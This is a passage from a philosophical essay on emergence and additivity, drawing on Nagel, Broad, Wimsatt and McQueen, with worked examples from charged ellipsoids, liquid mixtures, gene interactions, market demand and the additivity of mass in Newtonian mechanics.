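2. They come to rest only when no force pushes them along the surface. The electric potential, which is the energy per unit of charge, is then the same at every point on it.
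3. The potential at a point is the ordinary sum of the potentials due to all the separate charges. Each of these is proportional to the charge divided by its distance from the point.
4. For a given total charge, only one distribution makes that sum equal everywhere on the surface. On an ellipsoid, the density of this distribution is proportional to the fourth root of the curvature.

If the ellipsoid is round in cross-section and twice as long as it is wide, the curvature at the tips, measured as the product of the curvatures in the two main directions, is 16 times the curvature at the waist. The charge at the tips is therefore twice as dense. The law used in Step 3 adds the contributions of the pieces, yet the pattern that follows from it cannot be assembled from independent pieces. A second equal dose of charge doubles the density at every point, so the pattern can be built up in layers,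 though not in patches.

Nagel concluded that people had been confusing whether someone can build a system one part at a time with whether a theory of the parts accounts for it. Nobody could assemble the solar system planet by planet, but Newton's mechanics explains its motions. He also doubted that a sharp line separates wholes with interdependent parts from mere groupings. Köhler's example of a mere grouping was three stones on three continents, on the grounds that moving one has no effect on the others. According to physics, moving one does affect the others through gravity, though too slightly to detect.

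### Which laws a theory of the parts may contain

The ellipsoid is a good counterexample to Köhler, who had inferred from the interdependence of the parts that an analysis in terms of them was impossible. Calling the result a "sum" does not strengthen the counterexample. Under Nagel's definition, "the whole is not the sum of its parts" just means "the laws of the whole do not follow from a theory of the parts". This merges two claims that the parallel resistors had shown to be different, and anyone who meant ordinary addition may fairly complain that Nagel has changed the subject. Broad could not make that complaint, since he was already talking about deduction, but the definition only restates his question and leaves open which theories count.

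The choice of theory matters because a careless choice makes every whole the sum of its parts. Suppose a chemist adds to the theory of hydrogen and oxygen the statement that, when their atoms join in a certain arrangement, they form a liquid with a density of 1 gram per millilitre. The density of water then follows from the theory. Nagel's definition partly guards against this by requiring a theory that already explains the parts in other arrangements, but the chemist could add the statement about water to such a theory. To exclude that addition, Nagel would have to rely on his requirement that a worthwhile reduction should connect laws that had seemed unrelated, and whether it does so is not a matter of deduction alone.

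Banning every law that scientists discovered by studying wholes would be too strict. The derivation for the ellipsoid relies on Coulomb's law, which describes the force between two charges, and nobody could have learned it from a single charge. Kistler describes the resulting dilemma in *The Material Mind*. If "complete knowledge" of the parts covers only how they behave in isolation, then every property of a whole that depends on interactions is emergent, even in mechanics. If it includes the laws by which these particular parts form this particular whole, then nothing is emergent, but only because of how the critic has defined the phrase.

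Broad's idea of a law of composition suggests a position between the two. He would probably have allowed laws that scientists learned from other wholes, and excluded only laws that they could learn only from the whole in question. He could then accept every step of Nagel's argument. The properties of silver chloride do follow from a theory that includes the law for silver chloride. But Broad claimed that every true theory that entails those properties must include that law, or one equally specific, as a separate premise. The fact that a property may be derivable from one theory and not from another does not refute this claim, because the claim is about all true theories. Refuting it would require a true theory that derives the properties from general laws.

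Kistler objects that such a criterion makes emergence provisional, because a law that looks ultimate now may later be derived from a more general one. Kistler reports that chemists have since derived several of silver chloride's properties from general laws about the electrons in atoms. The possibility of later derivations is a good reason to doubt any particular example of emergence. But whether a law is ultimate doesn't depend on what people know, even though it can be hard to establish.

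### The fall of British emergentism

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin read the emergentists in this way in an influential 1992 history. He named the tradition from Mill to Broad British emergentism, and took its central idea to be *configurational forces*, which particles exert only in certain arrangements and never simply in pairs. McLaughlin considered this a coherent hypothesis that happened to be false. In his view, philosophers had found no mistake in it, and the tradition ended because quantum mechanics, which arrived just after Broad's book, began to explain chemical bonds without such forces.

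Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025) dispute this history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They found no evidence in writings of the period that people thought quantum mechanics had refuted emergentism. Several authors took it as support for the doctrine, and the physicist Niels Bohr wrote in 1933 that biology must accept life as an elementary fact. Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute emergentism's decline to philosophical criticism, especially from the logical empiricists, who wanted to unify the sciences and distrusted claims that some facts have no explanation. They endorse early objections, including one that Broad had no reason to think the laws of motion, unlike those of chemistry, could be known without experience. This is unfair to Broad, who said himself that the rule for combining forces comes from experiment. Hilbert and Sartenaer may be right about why philosophers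 lost interest, but they don't challenge McLaughlin's judgment that the doctrine is false.

The evidence for that judgment comes from calculations such as one that Kistler works through for the simplest molecule, a hydrogen ion with two protons and one electron. Physicists write an expression for the ion's energy, called the Hamiltonian, with four terms: the electron's energy of motion, its attraction to each of the two protons, and the repulsion between the protons. They then use the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, to calculate the lowest energy the ion can have at each distance between the protons. This energy is smallest when the protons are about 0.1 nanometres apart, because the electron can then spread around both. Moving the protons closer together or further apart takes energy, so the ion holds together. The three electrical terms have the same form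 for any charged particles, and no law in the calculation is peculiar to this ion, so its stability is not emergent by Broad's own test.

Larger molecules raise a difficulty that Broad would have recognised, since he mentioned acetone and propionaldehyde, which contain the same numbers of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms in different structures and behave very differently. Scerri (2024) points out in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure* that such compounds have identical Hamiltonians, and that philosophers of chemistry have long debated the fact that molecular structure does not strictly follow from quantum mechanics. Neither Nagel's definition nor Broad's test requires the structure to be derived. Nagel allowed the arrangement of the parts as a premise, and Broad let his archangel see the structure of atoms and assumed that anyone predicting a whole knows how its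 parts are arranged. A chemist who starts from the structure of acetone may therefore be able to derive its behaviour from general laws, even if those laws do not explain why the atoms have that structure rather than that of propionaldehyde.

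## Aggregative properties, tested in chemistry, biology and economics

Nagel and Broad asked what follows from a theory of the parts, whereas William Wimsatt, an American philosopher of biology, asked what happens to a property of a whole when someone rearranges the parts. He calls a property *aggregative* if the organisation of the parts makes no difference to it. *Aggregativity* (1997) summarises his conditions for aggregativity, and *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) develops them.

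### Wimsatt's four conditions

1. *Intersubstitution*: the property stays the same when the parts change places or when equivalent parts replace them.
2. *Size scaling*: adding or removing parts may change the amount of the property, but not its kind.
3. *Decomposition and reaggregation*: the property stays the same when someone takes the whole apart and reassembles it.
4. *Linearity*: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

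The mass of a heap of stones meets all four conditions in ordinary mechanics, although mass is not additive in special relativity. The stability of an arch fails the second condition, because removing a stone makes the arch collapse. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fails the fourth, because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately.

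An aggregative property need not be additive. If three amplifiers in a chain multiply a signal by two, three and five, the chain multiplies it by 30, whatever their order. Wimsatt counts this as aggregative because engineers measure amplification in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which the contributions add. By the same reasoning, resistors are aggregative as long as they are all in parallel, since their order doesn't matter and their conductances add. But both examples assume a single kind of connection. The 6-ohm and 3-ohm resistors make 9 ohms in series and 2 in parallel, and the order of amplifiers starts to matter in networks that mix series and parallel connections. To be aggregative without qualification, a property would have to meet the conditions under every physically possible way of dividing up the whole, and mass is the only example in Wimsatt's table that does.

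A formula alone is not enough to determine whether a property is aggregative. The ecologist Richard Levins proposed two formulas for the fitness of an animal that lives in several environments. If the environments alternate so quickly that the animal experiences only their average, its fitness is the average of its fitnesses in each. If they come in long spells, each of which it has to survive, its fitness is the product of its fitnesses in each environment, each raised to the power of the share of time spent there. For an animal that spends half its time in an environment where its fitness is 1 and half in one where it is 0.25, the first formula gives 0.625 and the second gives 0.5. Neither formula includes the order of the spells. But grouping the short spells of each kind together turns the first situation into the second, so order matters. Levins's derivations had assumed that it did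 not, and Wimsatt concludes that one has to check an equation's derivation as well as its form.

### Emergent but reducible

Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it fails one or more of the four conditions, and so depends on how the parts are organised. His example is an electronic oscillator, a circuit containing a coil, a capacitor and a resistor, in which current flows back and forth. The components do this only when they are connected in the right way. Yet engineers can deduce the frequency from the properties of the components. If the resistance is negligible, the frequency is 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance of the coil and C is the capacitance. A coil of 1 millihenry and a capacitor of 1 microfarad give about 5,000 cycles a second.

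Wimsatt's notion of reduction is looser than Nagel's. He counts a property as reduced once scientists have explained it by the properties and interactions of the parts, even if the explanation is not deductive and involves no laws. A follower of Nagel could reasonably be unimpressed if emergence were compatible only with this kind of reduction. But the oscillator example also meets Nagel's stricter standard, because the oscillator's frequency follows from general laws of electricity and a circuit diagram.

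Broad called a property "emergent" if its laws do not follow from more general laws. If chemists derive the properties of silver chloride from general laws about electrons, those properties were never emergent in Broad's sense, but they remain emergent in Wimsatt's because they still depend on how the atoms are arranged. Philosophers who defined emergence as a failure of derivation expected it to disappear as theories improved, but Wimsatt expects scientists to find more of it, because early theories tend to leave out interactions that later ones include.

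Wimsatt accepts that critics may fairly call this a very weak notion of emergence, since nearly every property except the conserved quantities of physics counts as emergent. *The Material Mind* points out that a quartz crystal stays transparent when its molecules change places or when a few of them are removed, although no single molecule is transparent. A property can therefore meet some of the conditions without being a mere aggregate. The same book also objects to the fourth condition, on the grounds that the stones in a heap attract one another by gravity and their masses still add. But Wimsatt's condition excludes only interactions that affect the property in question, and in Newtonian mechanics gravity does not affect mass.

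### Mixing ethanol and water

Pouring 50 ml of ethanol into 50 ml of water produces less than 100 ml. LibreTexts' *Volume of Mixing Demonstration*, a guide to a classroom experiment, gives about 970 ml for half a litre of each. Calculating from densities gives nearly the same proportion. At 25°C, 50 ml of water weighs 49.85 grams and 50 ml of ethanol weighs 39.26 grams, so the mixture weighs 89.11 grams. At a density of about 0.923 grams per millilitre, its volume is about 96.5 ml.

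Whether volume adds depends on how one divides the mixture of water and ethanol. If someone pours it into two glasses, the volumes in the glasses add up to the whole, but the volumes of the water and the ethanol before mixing do not. In Wimsatt's table, volume fails the fourth condition because of such interactions between substances. Dissolving a mole of table salt in plenty of water adds about 17 ml, so Wimsatt is wrong to write that salt water takes up less room than the water did by itself. The volume can shrink with magnesium sulphate, for which EveryScience's *Partial Molar Volume* gives a change of −1.4 ml per mole.

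Chemists can still express the volume as a sum by using *partial molar volumes*. The partial molar volume of ethanol in a mixture is the rate at which the total volume increases per mole of ethanol added, with the temperature, pressure and amount of water held constant. In the 96.5 ml mixture, the partial molar volumes are about 56.4 ml per mole for ethanol and 17.5 for water, compared with 58.7 and 18.1 in the pure liquids. The mixture contains 0.852 moles of ethanol and 2.77 moles of water, which contribute about 48 ml and 48.5 ml, adding up to 96.5 ml.

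Lecture notes from Kiel University prove that they must do so. Let V(n₁, n₂) be the volume of a mixture of n₁ moles of one substance and n₂ moles of the other.

1. Multiplying both amounts by any number α multiplies the volume by α, so V(αn₁, αn₂) = αV(n₁, n₂).
2. Differentiating both sides with respect to α, and then setting α to 1, gives n₁V₁ + n₂V₂ = V(n₁, n₂), where V₁ and V₂ are the partial molar volumes.

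The proof uses no chemistry beyond the fact that twice as much mixture takes up twice as much space, so it would also work if the liquids expanded on mixing. It works for resistors in parallel too, because doubling both resistances doubles the combined resistance. Suppose a 6-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor are in parallel. For small additions, the combined resistance grows by 1/9 of an ohm for each ohm added to the 6-ohm resistor, and by 4/9 for each ohm added to the 3-ohm resistor. Multiplying each rate by its resistance and adding the results gives 6/9 + 12/9 = 2 ohms, which is the combined resistance, but this sum does not explain why the pair has that resistance.

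Partial molar volumes are still useful, since chemists can use them to predict how a little more ethanol will change the volume of a mixture of known composition. But they restate the contraction without explaining it, because chemists obtain them by measuring how the mixture's volume varies. They also change with the mixture's composition, and they cannot be the sizes of the parts, since the value for magnesium sulphate is negative.

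An explanation has to come from the molecules, which pack more closely in the mixture than in the pure liquids. Benavides Bautista, Aguilar and Pizio (2024), in *Molecular dynamics simulations of water-ethanol mixtures*, tested how well a theory of the parts can account for this. They simulated 3,000 molecules at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, using existing models of water and ethanol. They calculated the forces between unlike molecules with a general rule that averages the molecules' diameters and takes the geometric mean of their attraction strengths. The simulated mixtures shrank most when about 40% of the molecules were ethanol, as real mixtures do. One model of water matched the measured contraction quite well and another was less accurate. Even the better model underestimated the heat that mixing releases.

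The volume of the mixture is therefore not the sum of the volumes of the two liquids. Those volumes alone do not determine it either, since 50 ml of water added to 50 ml of water does make 100 ml. The kinds and amounts of the molecules, together with the temperature and pressure, determine it. The volume can also be derived, at least approximately, from a theory of the parts, and the rule for unlike molecules is not specific to ethanol and water. So the contraction is not a good candidate for emergence in Broad's sense.

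### Interactions between mutations

Geneticists speak of *epistasis* when the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Suppose that mutations in two genes have these effects on an organism's fitness, its success in reproducing relative to the normal type:

| | Gene 2 normal | Gene 2 mutated |
|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 normal | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gene 1 mutated | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Separately, the mutations reduce fitness by 0.20 and 0.50. If the reductions added, the double mutant would have a fitness of 0.30, which is 0.05 below its actual fitness of 0.35. If each mutation instead multiplied fitness by a fixed factor, the double mutant would have a fitness of 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, which is 0.05 above its actual fitness. The mutations therefore partly compensate for each other on the additive scale and make each other worse on the multiplicative scale. Population geneticists usually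 use the multiplicative scale, on which the logarithms of fitness add.

By that standard, many pairs of genes do not interact. *Advancing Risk Gene Discovery Across the Allele Frequency Spectrum* reports that in large experiments on yeast, fewer than 5% of double mutants had growth significantly different from the product of the two single mutations' effects. Interactions can be more frequent among other sets of genes. *The synthetic lethal interaction between CDS1 and CDS2* describes an experiment that disabled pairs of genes in ten cell lines from uveal melanoma, an eye cancer. Disabling 105 of the pairs, a fifth of those tested, harmed the cells significantly more than expected in at least one line.

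The same kind of interaction occurs within a single gene, where biologists can test thousands of combinations. Birgy, Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis*, studied an enzyme that protects bacteria from the antibiotic amoxicillin. They made more than 14,000 double mutants, each with changes at two of the 11 amino acids in one stretch of the enzyme. They grew the mutants together in a quarter of the dose that stops bacteria with the unmutated enzyme from growing, and measured fitness by how each mutant's share of the population changed. Of the 209 single mutations, 72 were lethal in every combination. The effects of about 90% of the others depended on the second mutation, and most of these mutations did more harm when the enzyme was already impaired.

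Birgy and colleagues explained much of this pattern with a simple model of how proteins fold. The enzyme works only when it is folded, and the fraction of molecules that are folded is

P = 1/(1 + e^((ΔG₀ + ΔΔG)/RT)).

Here ΔG₀ is the folding energy of the normal enzyme, which they estimated at −4.5 kilocalories per mole, and ΔΔG is the change due to mutations. RT is a measure of thermal energy, about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. The model assumes that the energy changes add and that fitness is proportional to P. Suppose each of two mutations raises the folding energy by 3 kilocalories per mole. About 99.9% of the normal enzyme is folded, and 92% is folded with either mutation alone. With both, only 8% is folded, whereas multiplying the separate effects would give about 85%. The first mutation removes most of the enzyme's margin of stability, so the second reduces the folded fraction far more.

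Fitted to single and double mutants together, the model predicted epistasis with a rank correlation of 0.81 with the measurements, where 1 would mean it ranked every pair correctly. This figure overstates how well the model predicts, because the double mutants had helped to set its parameters. In a stricter test, which used only the single mutants to estimate the energy changes, the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7. Someone who knows the general folding curve and how each mutation acts alone can therefore predict a good part of how the mutations act together.

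The model did worse for amino acids close to each other. One mutation, which replaces a positively charged amino acid with a negatively charged one, is slightly harmful in most combinations but beneficial alongside some changes to its neighbour, apparently because it partly offsets their effect on the charge. Switching from resistance to conductance made the parallel circuit additive, but no change of scale can make the effects of these mutations additive. If they were additive on some scale that rises with fitness, a mutation that was harmful in one combination would be harmful in all of them.

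For interacting mutations, the combined effect on fitness is not the sum of the separate effects. Genes alone do not determine the combined effect, because fitness also depends on the environment. Without amoxicillin, for example, a damaged enzyme would matter much less. Nothing in the experiment suggests that genes and environment together fail to determine it. The folding model accounts for part of the interaction, and deriving the rest seems to require a theory of how neighbouring amino acids affect each other. This gap in one model gives no reason to think that a better theory could not fill it.

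Biologists have a practical reason to assume that effects add, since it makes prediction simpler. Wimsatt adapts a table by the geneticist Richard Lewontin that counts the equations needed to predict how one gene will evolve as part of a larger system. With no simplifying assumptions, a system of ten genes with two variants each requires 524,799 equations. Only one is needed if mating is random, the variants of different genes are statistically independent and the genes' effects do not interact (no epistasis). Wimsatt warns that such simplifications tempt scientists to forget the assumptions behind them and to claim that an organism is nothing but its genes.

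### Demand in a market

Total demand is easier to calculate than the fitness of a double mutant. If economists know how much of each good every person would buy at given prices, they can add up the quantities to get the total. But the total may not behave like the demand of any one person.

Suppose that Ann and Bob each have £12 to spend on apples and bread. Ann buys six loaves before anything else and spends what is left on apples. Bob buys six apples first and spends what is left on bread. The table shows what they buy before and after the prices change:

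| | Apples £1, loaves £2 | Apples £2, loaves £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 apples, 6 loaves | 3 apples, 6 loaves |
| Bob | 6 apples, 3 loaves | 6 apples, 0 loaves |
| Total | 6 apples, 9 loaves | 9 apples, 6 loaves |

Each of them obeys the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which says that if a person buys one basket of goods when they could afford a different one, they never buy the second basket when they could afford the first. Their combined purchases break this rule, so they could not be the choices of one consistent shopper. At the first prices, the pair spends £24 on 6 apples and 9 loaves, when they could have bought 9 apples and 6 loaves for £21. At the second prices, they spend £24 on 9 apples and 6 loaves, when they could have bought their earlier basket for £21.

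Between 1972 and 1974, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how little of the theory of individual demand carries over to the total. Their results concern *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want to consume minus the amount they already own. Under standard assumptions about preferences, three features of individual excess demand survive addition:

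- It is continuous, so small changes in prices lead to small changes in quantities.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.
- It satisfies Walras's law, which means that the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell.

These survive for simple reasons. For example, if each person's purchases and sales balance, the totals do too. The weak axiom compares what a person chose with what they could have afforded, and adding up people's choices does not preserve such comparisons.

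In Debreu's version of the theorem, any function of prices with these three features is the total excess demand of some group of consumers with ordinary, consistent preferences, as long as no price is too close to zero. The group needs no more members than there are goods. Total excess demand for a good can therefore rise with its price over some range, and a market can have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand. Economists cannot rule out either possibility just by assuming that each person chooses consistently.

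The theorem lets economists choose the consumers' preferences and possessions to fit the function, so it does not imply that every actual economy behaves strangely. In 1996 Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that the theory has testable consequences if observers know each person's income, the prices and the total quantities of goods.

Terence Gorman had already found, in 1953, the condition under which a group can be treated as a single *representative consumer* whatever the distribution of income. Each person's demand must have the form a(p) + b(p)m, where p is the set of prices and m is the person's income. The first term may differ between people, but b(p) must be the same for everyone, which means that at given prices everyone must spend an extra pound in the same way. Total demand then depends only on prices and total income, because moving a pound from one person to another doesn't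 change the total. Ann and Bob do not meet this condition. At the first prices, if £2 moves from Bob to Ann, she buys two more apples and he buys one loaf fewer. Real households are unlikely to meet it exactly either, since rich and poor people tend to spend extra money differently.

Total demand, unlike the volume of a mixture, is a sum. At given prices, people's preferences and incomes determine their individual demands, which add up to the total. But a law that holds for each person's demand may not hold for the total. In some groups everyone obeys the weak axiom and total demand violates it, so the premise that everyone obeys the axiom does not entail that the total does. A full description of Ann's and Bob's preferences and incomes does entail that their total violates the axiom, so the violation can be derived from facts about the parts.

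A group as a whole can also obey a law that some of its members break. A poor person who lives mainly on bread may buy more of it when its price rises, because they can no longer afford anything better. In 1983 Werner Hildenbrand proved that total demand for a good still falls as its price rises if everyone with the same income has the same demand, individual demand obeys the weak axiom of revealed preference, and higher incomes are never more common than lower ones. The last condition is unrealistic, because very low incomes are usually rarer than middle ones, but it is the kind of premise such a derivation needs, one about how incomes are distributed across the group.

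## Deriving the additivity of mass in Newtonian mechanics

Mass is additive in Newtonian mechanics, but Newton's three laws of motion do not include this rule. *The Epistemology of Contemporary Physics* (2024) lists it among several additivity principles on which most Newtonian arguments depend, although they rarely "appear in public". In 1966 the physicist Norman Feather, whom McQueen quotes, thought the rule deserved more scrutiny. Newton was an atomist, and Feather argued that without the rule nobody could move convincingly from the mechanics of particles to that of visible bodies.

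Some textbooks derive the additivity of mass from the laws for particles. Kibble and Berkshire (2004) do so in half a page of *Classical Mechanics*.

### Mass as a ratio of accelerations

Kibble and Berkshire first explain how to measure mass without assuming that masses add. When two bodies are far from everything else, each makes the other accelerate, and the accelerations point in opposite directions. For any two given bodies, the ratio of these accelerations is the same whatever their positions, velocities and internal states. If one is the standard kilogram and accelerates four times as fast as the other, the other has a mass of 4 kilograms. This method measures inertial mass, a body's resistance to acceleration, which is the mass in Newton's second law. A balance would be unsuitable because it compares gravitational masses, which determine how strongly bodies attract one another.

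On this definition, the statement that a 3-kilogram particle and a 4-kilogram particle make a 7-kilogram body is a prediction about how fast the pair would accelerate if it interacted with the standard kilogram. The definition alone does not guarantee that the prediction is true.

For systems of more than two bodies, Kibble and Berkshire also need the axiom that the acceleration one body produces in another does not depend on what else is present, and that the accelerations produced by several bodies add up. In terms of force, this is the rule that forces add as vectors. So the derivation of the additivity of mass starts from another additive rule, which Broad would have called a law of composition.

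### The three-particle derivation

Consider three isolated particles with masses m₁, m₂ and m₃ and accelerations a₁, a₂ and a₃. Let F₁₂ be the force on particle 1 due to particle 2, and so on.

1. By the second law, each particle's mass times its acceleration equals the total force on it. This gives m₁a₁ = F₁₂ + F₁₃, m₂a₂ = F₂₁ + F₂₃ and m₃a₃ = F₃₁ + F₃₂.
2. By the third law, any two particles exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so F₂₁ = −F₁₂, F₃₁ = −F₁₃ and F₃₂ = −F₂₃.
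3. When one adds the three equations, the six forces cancel in pairs, leaving m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + m₃a₃ = 0.
4. Suppose the force between particles 2 and 3 binds them rigidly into one body, so that their accelerations are equal. Then m₁a₁ = −(m₂ + m₃)a₂.
5. Two isolated bodies always satisfy m₁a₁ = −ma, where m and a are the mass and acceleration of the second body. The equation in step 4 has this form, with m₂ + m₃ in place of m. The mass of the composite body is therefore m₂ + m₃.

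Let particle 1 be the standard kilogram and let the other two have masses of 3 and 4 kilograms. If the bound pair accelerates at 1 m/s² in one direction, particle 1 accelerates at 7 m/s² in the opposite direction, as it would if it were interacting with a single 7-kilogram particle.

The derivation needs the third law. If the forces between particles 2 and 3 did not cancel, step 3 would leave a net internal force, and the pair could accelerate without any external force. Kibble and Berkshire point out that electromagnetic forces between charges in relative motion violate the third law, because the effect of one charge takes time to reach the other. Physicists account for the missing momentum by assigning it to the electromagnetic field, but the field is not one of the particles in the derivation.

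Kibble and Berkshire also exclude, by assumption, forces that would depend on three particles at once. They consider such forces possible but say that none are known where classical mechanics applies. These forces would resemble the configurational forces that, according to McLaughlin, the British emergentists believed in.

### Three gaps in the derivation

McQueen argues that the derivation falls short of the general rule in three ways. The simplest is that it covers only a composite of two particles. To extend it to larger composites, McQueen applies the same steps to N + 1 particles, one of which interacts with a composite made of the other N. The internal forces still cancel in pairs, so m₁a₁ equals minus the sum of mᵢaᵢ over the other N particles. If those N particles all have the same acceleration, the sum equals their total mass times that acceleration.

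The next gap in the derivation is the force on the composite. McQueen takes mass to be a body's resistance to acceleration when forces act on it, so finding the mass of the pair requires the force on the pair. In the numerical example, the total force is 3 newtons on the 3-kilogram particle, 4 newtons on the 4-kilogram particle and 7 newtons in the opposite direction on particle 1. Nobody doubts that the force on the pair is the sum of the first two, 7 newtons, but the laws for particles cover only forces on particles. Oregon State University's *Center of Mass*, a physics textbook chapter, calls this kind of sum surprising because it adds forces that act on different masses, which introductory courses teach students never to do.

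One might apply the third law to particle 1 and the pair, but McQueen thinks one should derive the third law for composites instead of assuming it. His argument has four steps:

1. Removing the pair means removing at least one of its particles, which would change the acceleration of particle 1. The pair therefore exerts some force on particle 1.
2. That force must be the whole force that the pair's two particles exert on particle 1. Otherwise, the total force on particle 1 would differ from the total already given.
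3. Removing particle 1 would change the motion of the pair, so particle 1 exerts some force on the pair.
4. The pair cannot change unless one of its particles does. If the force on the pair were anything other than the sum of the forces on its particles, at least one of those would not be the total force on its particle, as the set-up says it is.

The force on the pair is then the sum of the forces on its parts, and it is equal and opposite to the force on particle 1. Steps 2 and 4 assume that a force on the pair is nothing over and above the forces on its particles. This is hard to deny, but it is a principle about wholes, not one of Newton's laws. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer disputes that people can know such principles without experience. Perry sees nothing wrong with assuming that forces add, as long as what is being explained is specific to mass.

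Kibble and Berkshire need this argument less than McQueen suggests. They define mass by a ratio of accelerations, and step 4 of their derivation already gives that ratio for particle 1 and the pair. The mass of the pair therefore follows from their definition, without reference to the force acting on it.

The remaining gap is harder to close. The derivation assumes that all the parts of the composite have the same acceleration, which is not true of a jelly, a gas or a vibrating crystal. It is not always true of rigid bodies either. If the 3-kilogram and 4-kilogram particles circle each other at opposite ends of a rigid rod, they accelerate in opposite directions, each towards the other. Step 4 therefore requires the pair to be rigid and not rotating. Until someone removes this restriction, the textbook derivation proves the rule only for a special class of bodies. This limitation is also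 why McQueen thinks the case causes trouble for Nagel's theory of reduction.

### The centre of mass

According to McQueen, Feather wanted a result that would hold exactly for any motion of the parts, and got it by treating the composite as if it were located at its centre of mass. For two particles at positions x₂ and x₃, this is the point

x = (m₂x₂ + m₃x₃)/(m₂ + m₃).

If the 4-kilogram particle is 7 metres from the 3-kilogram one, the centre of mass is 4 metres from the 3-kilogram particle and 3 metres from the other. Differentiating the position of the centre of mass twice with respect to time gives its acceleration, (m₂a₂ + m₃a₃)/(m₂ + m₃). By the second law, the numerator is the sum of the forces on the two particles, so the total force on the pair equals (m₂ + m₃) times the acceleration of its centre of mass. Suppose the 3-kilogram particle accelerates at 1 m/s² and the 4-kilogram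 particle at 8 m/s². The total force is 3 + 32 = 35 newtons and the centre of mass accelerates at 5 m/s², so the mass of the pair is 35/5 = 7 kilograms.

One of McQueen's two objections is that a composite whose parts are in different places is not located at any single point, so no theory of the parts could entail that the composite is at its centre of mass. Perry is "not even remotely sympathetic" to this worry, agreeing that the composite is not at a single point but regarding the movement of the centre of mass as just a useful way to describe how a spread-out object moves.

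McQueen's other objection is that the reasoning is circular. The centre of mass matters in Newtonian mechanics because the total force on a system equals its total mass times the acceleration of that point, and this already assumes that the system's mass is m₂ + m₃. Someone who did not yet know the mass of a composite could choose a different point and get a different mass. To show this, McQueen replaces the sum of the masses in the denominator of the centre-of-mass formula with the square root of the sum of their squares. For masses of 3 and 4 kilograms, this is √(9 + 16) = 5. The new point accelerates at 35/5 = 7 m/s², and dividing the force of 35 newtons by this acceleration gives a mass of 5 kilograms for the pair.

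McQueen thinks no one should accept the rival point, because its position depends on where one starts measuring. Measured from the 3-kilogram particle, it is 28/5 = 5.6 metres away. Measured from a place 10 metres further back, the particles are at 10 and 17 metres and the rival point is at 98/5 = 19.6 metres, which is 9.6 metres from the 3-kilogram particle and beyond the 4-kilogram one. The centre of mass is 4 metres from the 3-kilogram particle in both cases, since 28/7 = 4 and 98/7 − 10 = 4.

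That objection does not apply to some other candidates, because they do not depend on where one starts measuring. McQueen mentions the average position of the parts, the position of the most central part and the position of the most massive part. The table compares some of these points for the same pair of particles. In each column the accelerations of the two particles are different, but the total force is always 35 newtons. Each entry is the total force divided by the acceleration of the chosen point.

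| Point chosen to represent the pair | 3 kg at 5 m/s², 4 kg at 5 m/s² | 3 kg at 1 m/s², 4 kg at 8 m/s² | 3 kg at 9 m/s², 4 kg at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of mass | 7 kg | 7 kg | 7 kg |
| McQueen's rival point | 5 kg | 5 kg | 5 kg |
| Midpoint | 7 kg | 7.8 kg | 6.4 kg |
| Heavier particle | 7 kg | 4.4 kg | 17.5 kg |

When both particles accelerate at 5 m/s², every point except McQueen's rival gives the pair a mass of 7 kilograms. The rival point accelerates at 7 m/s², even though neither particle does. When the particles accelerate differently, the midpoint and the heavier particle each give the pair a mass that depends on how the particles move.

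Perry shows that one can at least find the centre of mass without adding any masses. For two particles, it divides the line between them in the inverse ratio of their masses. If the masses are in the ratio 3 to 4 and the particles are 7 metres apart, the centre of mass is 4 metres from the lighter particle and 3 metres from the heavier. For three particles at the corners of a triangle, one draws a line from each corner to the centre of mass of the other two, and the lines meet at the centre of mass of all three. A similar method works for four particles that do not lie in a plane, using the faces of the tetrahedron they form. Three particles in a straight line are harder, so Perry starts with one particle slightly off the line and gradually moves it back.

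This makes the method for finding the point non-circular, but it doesn't explain why we should use that point rather than the midpoint. The table suggests a reason. Suppose a weighted average of the particles' positions, with fixed weights w and 1 − w, represents the pair, and the pair has a single mass M however its parts move. Then m₂a₂ + m₃a₃ must equal M(wa₂ + (1 − w)a₃) for every possible a₂ and a₃. This requires Mw = m₂ and M(1 − w) = m₃, and adding these gives M = m₂ + m₃. The centre of mass is therefore the only weighted average that gives the pair a constant mass, and that mass is the sum of the particles' masses.

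Kibble and Berkshire seem to have something like this in mind. In one exercise, they drop the assumption that particles 2 and 3 are rigidly bound and ask which position for the pair would keep the two-body law true. Elsewhere they write that the laws "prescribe the meaning of the 'position' of an extended body". On this view, Feather's choice of point is not arbitrary. But the view relies on the premise that a composite has a constant mass and obeys the same law as a particle. If that premise is part of what "the mass of a composite" means, the derivation is complete and even meets the standard of the core deducibility theory. If not, the premise is an extra assumption about wholes.

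### McQueen's repair

McQueen looks for a derivation that does not single out any special point. He argues that when the parts of a body accelerate differently, there is often no fact about what the whole body's acceleration is. It could be the average acceleration of all the parts, the average of some of them, or the acceleration of the most massive part, and none of these is obviously wrong. McQueen calls these values admissible precisifications, meaning acceptable ways of making a vague quantity precise. For two particles that accelerate at slightly different rates in the same direction, he suggests that the admissible values are all those between the two.

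To get from many accelerations to one mass, McQueen uses an idea of the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense of being fundamental or similar to fundamental properties, and that naturalness helps to determine which property a word refers to. The fundamental properties of Newtonian particles have precise values. McQueen therefore proposes that "mass" refers, where possible, to whichever precise value is the most accurate measure of a body's resistance to acceleration. The procedure is then as follows:

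1. Take the total force on the composite and all the admissible values of its acceleration.
2. For each possible mass of the composite, multiply that mass by every admissible acceleration and compare the results with the force.
3. Reject any mass for which none of the results equals the force.
4. Of the remaining masses, choose the one whose results are closest to the force overall.

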